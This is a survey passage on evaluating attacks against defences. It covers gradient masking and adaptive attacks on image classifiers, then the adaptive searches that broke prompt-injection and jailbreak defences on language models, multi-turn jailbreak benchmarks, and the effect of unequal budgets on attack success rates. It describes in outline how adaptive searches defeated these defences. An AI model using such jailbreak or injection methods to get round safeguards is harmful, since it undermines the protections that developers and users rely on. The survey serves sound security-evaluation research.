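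Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven of the 13 evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two.

One of the two defences had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, and the attack used to evaluate it scored 0.04 on the test. The evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the network could change while the attack was searching. With the statistics frozen and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, and the original attack did not take the detector into account. Zimmermann and colleagues have two tests for such systems. In one,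 the planted failure must escape detection, and in the other, the attack must trigger the detector. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on these tests. An attack aimed at the classifier and detector together scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Every defence in the sample turned out to be much weaker than its inventors had reported, so the figure of 11 out of 13 is an estimate of how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not of how many published evaluations are bad. With only 13 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%.

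In the first of the two misses, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the network had predicted instead of the correct label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't reveal this bug because the planted classifier is always right before the attack. In the second miss, on the feature-scattering defence, the random attack succeeded on more than 75% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder, so passing it was only weak evidence that an attack was strong.

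A test can also be too hard. Four of the stronger attacks failed the test even though they had broken these defences. Even stronger attacks may exist, or the planted failures may have been harder to find than the natural ones. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the result with the random attack. If no version gives a near-perfect score, or if random guessing does about as well, the attack fails the test.

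More worryingly, the planted failure may be easier to find than a natural one. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the search cannot waste steps on the wrong rival class, the weakness that MultiTargeted exploited. PGD's equal-sized steps also tend to push pixels to their limits, which is exactly where the planted point lies. The test also replaces the network's last layer, which may disable a defence that works through that layer. For example, applying the standard version of the test to the dummy-class network would delete the dummy classes, which are the reason AutoAttack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues say that unusual designs need a version of the test built for them.

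### Comparing the search with an exact answer

On a small enough network, a verifier can find every failure that the search missed. The digit classifier in the first section was the worst of four that Tjeng and colleagues checked exactly. The four share a design, and each was trained to resist changes up to its own limit.

| Limit (0–1 scale) | Error before attack | Error PGD found | Exact error | Share of breakable images PGD missed |
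|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column excludes images the network misclassified before any attack. At a limit of 0.1, PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was only 0.27 percentage points too high, but PGD missed one in nine breakable images.

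PGD was far more likely to miss a failure when the image's nearest one lay close to the limit. This makes sense, because only a small part of the failing region is then within reach. It also suggests a low-compute way to choose which images get extra restarts. A tester can repeat the attack with a slightly larger limit and give the restarts to the images that fail there but survived at the real limit.

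Marro and Lombardi (2023) report more encouraging results from a broader comparison in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They ran seven attacks on about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using nine networks per dataset, then found the nearest failure with an exact solver. The nearest failure found by any attack was on average 4.09% farther away than the true nearest on MNIST and 2.21% farther on CIFAR-10. Attack settings that required less computation, taking about eight hours on one ordinary desktop computer, did about as well. The choice of attacks mattered more than the number, and three well-chosen attacks tracked the true distances nearly as consistently as all seven.

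This contradiction is smaller than it looks, because small errors in distance can produce a fair number of wrong verdicts when many images have failures near the limit. Suppose the limit is 8 and an image's nearest failure is at 7.8. An attack that overshoots by 4% finds a failure at 8.1, so a test with a fixed limit records the image as robust. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% to 16% of images on which the solver did not reach an exact answer, and those may have been hard for the attacks too.

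Both comparisons cover networks that are tiny by current standards. Marro and Lombardi's had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and even the best of their CIFAR-10 networks classified barely half of unaltered images correctly. Marro and Lombardi say that their results may not carry over to other defended models. The obvious use for exact answers is to train a small network with a new defence, compute the exact answers for it, and compare them with what the attack finds. A large gap is a clear warning, but a small one is only mildly reassuring because the full-sized network may be harder to search.

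Even an exact verifier's result may not hold for a deployed network, because the verifier analyses an idealised calculation while the network runs on hardware that rounds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) built networks that exploit this difference. One classified 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and the verifiers tested did not cover every such setting. These networks were built to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks do, but a tester should still run the model in the form in which people will use it.

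### What 10,000 restarts missed

When a network is too large for exact answers, the best remaining check is a search that works on a different principle from the original one. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) built one in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* for networks with piecewise linear layers, which most image classifiers had at the time. The allowed inputs to such a network divide into a vast number of regions, and the network is exactly linear inside each one, so finding the nearest failure within a region is a standard problem that solvers handle well.

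Unlike PGD, which searches outward from near the original image, this attack starts from a failure and searches back towards the original. It takes a training image of another class, moves it towards the original until it is just short of changing class, and solves the region there. Then it samples points around the closest failure so far, solves their regions, and moves to any closer failure it finds. It solves up to 500 regions from each of five starting images.

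Croce and colleagues tried it on the adversarially trained digit classifier released by Mądry and colleagues. That network was trained to resist limited changes to each pixel, but this test limited the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. They compared the method with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label. The figures are robust accuracies on 500 images.

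| Limit on total change | PGD, one run | PGD, 10,000 runs | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 steps | Region-by-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0.0% |

At a limit of 2.0, PGD failed 10,000 times in a row on each of at least 252 images that the other attack broke. The restart formula gives an upper bound of 0.03% on PGD's hit probability for any one of those images. That bound applies only to this version of PGD, which used runs of 40 steps and a fixed step size of a quarter of the limit. Longer runs or smaller steps might have done better, but Croce and colleagues did not report any.

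The new region-by-region attack was more consistent than the others, though not always stronger. In the main experiments it was at most five percentage points behind the best result, while each of the other attacks was at least 50 points behind in at least one case. On a digit network trained against the same kind of limit as the test, PGD with 10,000 runs cut accuracy to 36.6% at a limit of 2.5, compared with 41.6% for the new attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack was slightly better on average on CIFAR-10. The new attack was also slow, taking 150 hours on one graphics processor for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 18 hours for each limit with PGD.

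PGD would have passed some of the simpler checks on the released digit network. The network's measured accuracy under PGD fell steadily as the limit grew and was close to zero at 3.0. At a limit of 2.0, accuracy was 27.6 points lower with 10,000 runs than with one, which should have worried a tester but gave no indication that it could fall another 50 points.

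## Adapting the search to the system under test

The 10,000 restarts that missed so many failures on the digit network all ran the same search. Extra runs help only if each one has some chance of success. That chance can be close to zero if a defence gives the search useless gradients, or if the search maximises something other than failure. A tester who then increases the budget tenfold mostly gets more misses. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

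### Three ways to lose the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three kinds of gradient masking that follow directly from the design of a defence, and develops a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because some step of the calculation has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros, and so does 0.67. A tiny change usually leaves the code as it was, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the defence as normal to get the model's answer, but use a smooth stand-in for the awkward step when computing the gradient. If the defence is a clean-up step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, and $g(x)$ stays close to $x$, the simplest stand-in treats $g$ as if it did nothing:

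$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Thermometer encoding's inventors designed an attack for it, which left accuracy at 50% on a network without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding in their attack and reduced accuracy to 0%. On a network with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under the first attack and 30% under the second, well below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. Training against the weaker attack had not made the network resistant to the stronger one.

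Stochastic gradients arise when the defence changes the image or the network at random, so that each gradient describes only one random draw. Here the attacker averages over many draws $t_1,\dots,t_n$ at every step:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They considered an attack on the full range computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

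Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long calculations, which multiply many slopes together. For example, the product of fifty slopes of 0.5 is less than a quadrillionth. PixelDefend runs every image through a long clean-up by a generative model. Its reported accuracy was 46%, but an attack that used a stand-in for the clean-up reduced this to 9%. Another remedy is to search only among images that the clean-up would leave unchanged, so that the clean-up drops out of the gradient.

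Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims, but no proof, of robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on one of these three effects. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracy between 0% and 9%, and one partially, leaving 55%. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their claims.

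Athalye and colleagues ran each attack for as many steps as it needed to converge, from 100 to 10,000, so these comparisons did not use equal budgets. But extra steps alone do not help where the gradient is exactly zero.

### Thirteen defences that fell in 2020

By 2020, most papers proposing a new defence included some kind of adaptive attack on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and bypassed all of them. Nearly all the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, although three of the thirteen papers didn't explicitly test one. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting the attack to their own.

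Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random, but they reported results for all of them. Some defences kept accuracy above zero. One that blends each image with others fell from about 57% to 43.9%, which is roughly the accuracy of its underlying network without the blending.

One of the thirteen needed only a better-run search. It combined several networks and trained them to disagree about the wrong classes, which left the gradients perfectly usable. Tramèr and colleagues kept the original attack's objective and improved the rest in stages:

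| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Several runs of the different attack | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no difference, so they switched to one that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original. The attack's settings probably caused the plateau, rather than any limit of gradient attacks, since Pintor and colleagues later reduced this defence's accuracy to zero using only gradients.

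Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, needed a new objective. It tries to detect altered images by adding random noise and watching the scores. Let $m_i(x)$ be the predicted class's lead over class $i$. The detector computes how much of that lead the noise removes,

$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[m_i(x+\delta)\big],$$

and rejects the image if the loss is too large for any $i$. PGD maximises the lead of a wrong class, so it produces images with abnormally large leads, and the detector catches them. Extra steps would tend to make the lead larger still. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change have the opposite problem, because their images sit so close to the boundary that noise easily flips the label.

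Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image whose scores matched it, by minimising $\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|^2$. The altered images always fooled the classifier and usually looked normal to the detector. It caught 17% of them, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise, compared with the 71.4% claimed in the original paper. Averaging the new objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%. The original evaluation had also averaged over the noise, but it used PGD's usual objective, and the attack mostly failed.

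A third case compares the two remedies on one system, a defence that gives each class a detector with a score $h_i$ and chooses the class with the highest score. Its inventors attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. Even a perfect optimiser could fail with this objective, because raising every score equally increases it without changing the label. For example, if the right class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, adding 10 to every score raises the objective from 3 to 13, but the right class still scores highest. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised its lead over the others, which cut accuracy from 55% to 37%. In a second version of the defence, where a separate classifier picks the label, a similar change cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps to 200 and making ten runs then lowered accuracy by only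 about one more point.

Breaking some defences takes a search that is both better aimed and larger. The k-winners-take-all network has a loss surface so jagged that PGD with 400 steps found failures only by luck. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the surface by averaging over 20,000 random changes to the image at each of 100 steps. This took about two million evaluations per image, thousands of times more than PGD, and cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

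### How much of this a program can do

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that they broke completely, and it can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work anyway. They noticed that experts keep reusing the same components, and wrote a program that searches over combinations of them:

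1. The program tries removing layers of the network, or giving them smooth stand-ins, to get a version that is easier to attack. Only failures that also work on the real network count.
2. It tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and objective on 100 images and keeps the best quarter.
3. It doubles the number of images, tests the remaining combinations again, and continues until one is left.
4. It repeats the search on the images that survived, normally until it has a sequence of three attacks.

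On ten of the 24 defences tested, the program lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the other fourteen, it did about as well as AutoAttack, usually in less time.

The two largest gains depended on larger budgets. On one k-winners-take-all network, AutoAttack left accuracy at 64.91%, and the program lowered it only to 63.56% at its normal limit of three seconds or less per image for each attack. Raising the limit to 30 seconds lowered accuracy to 17.70%, but those attacks took 2,280 minutes to run, compared with 157 for AutoAttack. The other gain, of 50.8 points, came from a sequence of eight attacks; three attacks gained 38.1 points on the same defence. Three of the program's ten successes were on defences that combined existing networks with known tricks, such as random rotation, which it already had the tools to handle. On five leading adversarially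 trained networks, the program changed AutoAttack's result by less than a tenth of a point.

Comparisons with hand-made attacks were mixed. Yao and colleagues removed from the program the method that had lowered another k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 0.16%, and the program found a different attack that lowered accuracy to 2.31%. On a detector that Tramèr and colleagues had brought to 0%, the program reached 3.07%. On a third defence, its eight attacks left 26.87% accuracy, compared with 31.6% for the best attack by the defence's inventors.

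These results weaken the slogan more than the argument behind it. Yao and colleagues automated much of the trial and error, but they used components that people had invented, and they say experts will still have to design new ones. A defence that none of these components can handle would still look strong.

A language model can, in principle, read a defence's code and write a new attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this on published image defences and on simpler ones written like homework exercises. Their agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These numbers are a poor guide to what current language models can do, because the models have improved so much since March 2025. The gap between exercises and real code is still a reason not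 to judge an automated attacker on toy problems.

### Fixed attacks and tuned search on language models

Language-model testing has repeated much of this history. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its developer's rules. A prompt injection is text that an outsider plants in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user. Many defences against both were tested with a fixed list of old attacks or a small general-purpose search.

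*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve such defences. Some add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some rely on a secret check. Most had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack method for each defence. Each method repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the system's responses, keeps the most promising attacks and revises them. One method trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Another has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per test case. The ASR exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defences.

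Tests of two defences against prompt injection show how much adapting the search can change the measured attack success rate. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On 80 tasks where a model uses tools such as email, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time on some models. The full results, shown below, are less uniform. Each cell gives the attack success rate under one fixed attack template, then under the search.

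| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON (a secret check) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

MetaSecAlign is specially trained to resist injections, so even its "none" row includes one defence. The GPT-5 Mini column shows why a test needs an undefended baseline. The fixed attack scored 0% on that model with every defence, but it also scored 0% with no defence, so the result doesn't show whether any of the defences worked. The search scored 75% with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have helped, or the search may only have needed longer. PIGuard defended the other two models best, but with it Gemini completed only 39%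 of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the search made only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

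The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and results varied widely between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to do much better than one, as restarts often do for image attacks.

At least one attacker can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is very low. In the competition's test of MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions worked without the defence and 0.4% worked with it. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, an attacker would need about 750 attempts for a 95% chance of success. MELON may well have made attacks harder on that task, although it did not prevent all of them.

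Nasr and colleagues replaced a fixed template with a search that both adapted to the target and made hundreds of attempts, so their main experiments can't show how much of the rise in attack success rate came from adaptation and how much from the number of attempts. Their test of the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, comes closest to separating the two. The search reached 76% without information about the defence and 95% with a full description of it, and they report no change in budget between these conditions.

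### What further turns gave

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran a more direct comparison. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a submitted paper, each with an automatic check for failure. One language model attacks and another defends, for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees all the earlier replies, but the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones. Three models played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

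| Defender | ASR, first round only | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A tester who scored only the first round would have concluded that all three models were nearly immune. Success was still rising at round 15, so the figures in the right-hand column are not upper limits.

This table alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed about 14% of the time, close to Gemini's 16.8%. Against the other two defenders, the attackers had no first-round success in 315 contests, but their chance per attempt could still be as high as about 0.95%, enough to produce a 13% success rate over 15 rounds.

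Jain and colleagues gave every attacker up to 15 attempts and varied whether it could see its earlier attempts and the replies. On three of the 21 scenarios, attackers with this history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests (36%), and those without it succeeded in none of 36. The 95% upper confidence limit on the second rate is about 8%. Most of the gain on these scenarios therefore came from adaptation. An attacker with no memory may also keep producing much the same message, so its 15 attempts would explore less than 15 varied ones. The control didn't cover the other 18 scenarios, where adaptation could matter more or less.

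Attacks that had adapted to one model often failed on another. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests. The messages worked again on the original defender in 67% of trials, but on a different defender in only 12%. Success also depended on the direction of transfer. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A fixed list of attacks collected on one model can therefore make another model look safer than it is.

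The defender's memory also affected the attack success rate. With the attacker's instructions held constant, the rate was 31% when the defender had access to earlier rounds and 57% when it did not. Testers should choose the condition that matches how people will use the system, since each represents a different attacker.

### Why language models have no standard attack

For image classifiers, a tester can run AutoAttack and get a score that can be compared with hundreds of others. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, argue that no such standard attack exists for jailbreaks, because no existing attack meets six requirements at once. It would have to work without access to the model's internals, transfer to new models and requests, adapt to the defence, need little manual work, run efficiently, and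 produce replies that are actually harmful.

Gradient-based search is much easier with images than with text. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, so a gradient gives a usable direction, but text changes by a whole word or word-piece at a time. Nasr and colleagues point out that one well-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to choose 20 word-pieces. The most capable models are also closed, so outsiders have no access to their gradients, and companies often add separate filters around these models. Methods that need only the model's replies avoid these problems, but many depend on prompts that an expert has to rewrite for each target.

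Measuring success is also harder, because the judge may count a vague or useless reply as harmful. Limbach and colleagues compared automated judges with human raters and found that the judges overstated ASR by up to 213%. With an error that large, a reported 60% would correspond to a true rate of about 19%. A lenient judge makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which can partly cancel the underestimate from a weak search without the tester noticing.

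Limbach and colleagues propose a candidate for the missing standard. Their attacking model writes prompts, the target replies, and a judge scores how harmful each reply is. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write prompts like the high-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats. The procedure stays the same for every defence and needs only the target's replies. Most of the rival attacks they tested had the same budget of 512 replies per harmful request, and the new method was the strongest on most models.

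Because this attack learns from a judge, it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Limbach and colleagues checked for this with a second automated judge and with human raters, and the attack still outperformed its strongest rival. Their tests covered two families of open models, several defences and one commercial system with an undisclosed filter. AutoAttack's first test was far broader, but the dummy-class network still evaded it.

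## Comparing and confirming results from searches of different size

Limbach and colleagues gave most of the attacks they compared the same budget of 512 replies per request. Many published comparisons use unequal budgets, which can make an attack that gets more attempts look stronger than it is. Unequal budgets distort comparisons between models in the same way.

### One reply against 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a test by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open language model. Huang and colleagues had reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient attack, on 31%. For GCG, they ran all 500 steps, took the final prompt and sampled one reply. For their own method, they sampled eight replies at each of 49 sampling settings, or 392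 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it was harmful.

The 89% figure is roughly ASR@392 and the 31% figure is ASR@1, where ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. A request with only a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 replies, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful on a request if any of 392 prompts from its 500 steps worked.

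They also checked whether the sampling settings made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had concluded. They drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests at each setting. ASR@1 stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but ASR@49 rose as the sampling became more random. More random sampling lowered the hit probability of many requests but raised that of others from almost zero to slightly higher. An average over single replies hides such a change, as it did in the earlier example, where it ranked two models in the wrong order.

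The same problem affects baselines. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, with about 50 attempts each, against 160 plain requests sent once each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests had a success rate of 31%, the best attack 88%, and most of the other attacks less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, with very random sampling, the success rate was 83%.

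This shows that the original baseline was unfair, but not that the model gives harmful answers to 83% of harmful requests. The two teams used different judges, and some of the 160 requests are innocuous, such as one asking how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Sampling fifty replies per request also gives the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one.

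### The same budget for every attack

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks under the same limits on target calls, meaning replies from the model under test. On 200 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, it compared TAP, in which a language model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, with Best-of-N, which keeps resending the request with small random changes to its characters. TAP had the higher success rate at five calls, 60.5% to 43.5%, but Best-of-N led at 100 calls, 96.0% to 91.5%. With 200 requests, TAP's lead at five calls is unlikely to be due to chance, but Best-of-N's lead at 100 is only about two standard errors.

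Averages over five models and 100 other requests also change with the budget. The table gives ASR for five of the eight attacks that He and colleagues ranked.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
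| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |

PAIR, in which a language model revises one prompt after each reply, ranked last of the eight methods at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. Only ReNeLLM kept the same rank at every budget. A comparison at any single budget would therefore have been misleading about the others.

The number of calls matters just as much when judging a model. He et al. also attacked three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table below shows the average attack success rate (ASR) across the three. He et al. developed the new attack themselves.

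| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 19.0% | 46.0% | 59.7% | 70.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 4.7% | 14.7% | 21.0% | 35.3% |
| TAP | 3.7% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Best-of-N | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 7.0% |

A tester who ran TAP with one call per request would report that these models fail about 4% of the time. With 20 calls, the reported rate would be 35%, and it was still rising at that point. But extra calls can't make up for a poor choice of attack. Best-of-N with 20 calls found fewer failures than the new attack did with one.

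Attacks that unfold over a conversation can have larger search budgets that are easy to overlook. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five such attacks on 159 requests. In the "abundant" condition, each attack kept its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. In the "limited" condition, all five had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and none could restart. The paper also compared the verdicts of each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table gives the results on GPT-5.

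| Attack | Abundant, own judge | Limited, own judge | Abundant, three judges | Limited, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranked last under the original conditions but second when all the attacks had the same budget and judging. The smaller budget hardly affected Crescendo's attack success rate (ASR), but it cut the ASR of three other attacks by more than two-fifths. Foot-in-the-Door's ASR fell six points because of the smaller budget and 59 points because of the stricter judging.

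The limited condition disadvantages some attack designs more than others. X-Teaming relies on restarting with a new strategy, and the ban on restarts removed that option as well as reducing the number of exchanges. The results therefore show how well the attacks perform in one short conversation, and dividing the ten exchanges differently might change their ranking. The three-judge rule may also have excluded some real successes.

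### What to count

"The same budget" can mean several things, and two attacks with equal budgets in one unit can have very different budgets in another.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Chances to succeed | Size: an attempt may be one reply or a 50-message conversation |
| Target calls | Contact with the model under test | Work done elsewhere, length of replies |
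| Attacker calls | Use of a helper model to write prompts | Size of the helper |
| Tokens (word-pieces) | Amount of text, and roughly the price | Differences between models |
| Time | Delay in practice | Speed of the hardware |
| Floating-point operations | Total arithmetic | Closed models, whose size outsiders don't know |

He and colleagues prefer target calls because every attack on a closed model has to make them and anyone can count them. Their count includes refusals, blocked replies and any calls that an attack makes while warming up. But an attack that makes few target calls may still make many attacker calls. To succeed on 60% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call per request and an average of 17.5 attacker calls, while PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 attacker calls. Neither attack needed fewer calls of both kinds, so He and colleagues report the two counts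 separately. They concede that their method leaves out tokens, prices and the time that people spend writing prompt templates.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, convert everything to floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. Let $M$, $A$ and $J$ stand for the target model, the attacker model and the judge. One step of three attacks then costs

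$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{reply}} + 2N_J L_J$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = c_{\text{template}} + 131 \times 2N_M L_{\text{prompt}}$$

The template attack puts the request into a ready-made prompt. GCG runs the model on 128 candidate prompts at every step, and Ehghaghi and colleagues count the gradient as three more runs, for a total of 131. In their tests, a prompt was typically about 100 tokens long, a reply 250 and the judge's input 2,000. When the target and the judge are the same size, one GCG step therefore uses about seven times as much compute as one template attempt.

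Ehghaghi and colleagues compare attacks by plotting attack success rate (ASR) against the computation used and finding how much each attack needs to reach 50%. On a model without safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps, so their ASRs were identical, but GCG took more than six times as much computation as the template attack to reach 50%.

This measure has drawbacks for comparing models. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on a model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so attacking it would have taken far more computation even if it were no harder to break. The tester's judge also accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the computation in a template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model, and an attacker who reads the replies in person wouldn't need a judge. These tests also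 ran GCG for only ten steps, a fiftieth of its usual run, so their ASRs understate what it can do.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for automated model testing, records model calls, time and FLOPs, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling replies to it. Nearly all of GCG's effort goes into finding the prompt, while nearly all of Best-of-N's goes into sampling. The distinction matters because an attacker can reuse a good prompt but must repeat the sampling every time. The toolbox also corrects errors in how earlier programs divided text into tokens. With the same attack, model and requests, these corrections raised ASR by up to 28%, so a report should name the software and its version.

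### How much effort to assume

Researchers disagree about how much effort a test should allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the twelve re-tested defences, assume the attacker has ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They accept defences that rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if the computation is infeasible for anyone. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't qualify.

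Carlini and colleagues say the evaluation method should depend on the purpose of the test. A team that wants to stop outsiders from fooling a spam filter needs a different evaluation from a team that wants to find the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system. In both evaluations, the attacker should know how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers generated for each input, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

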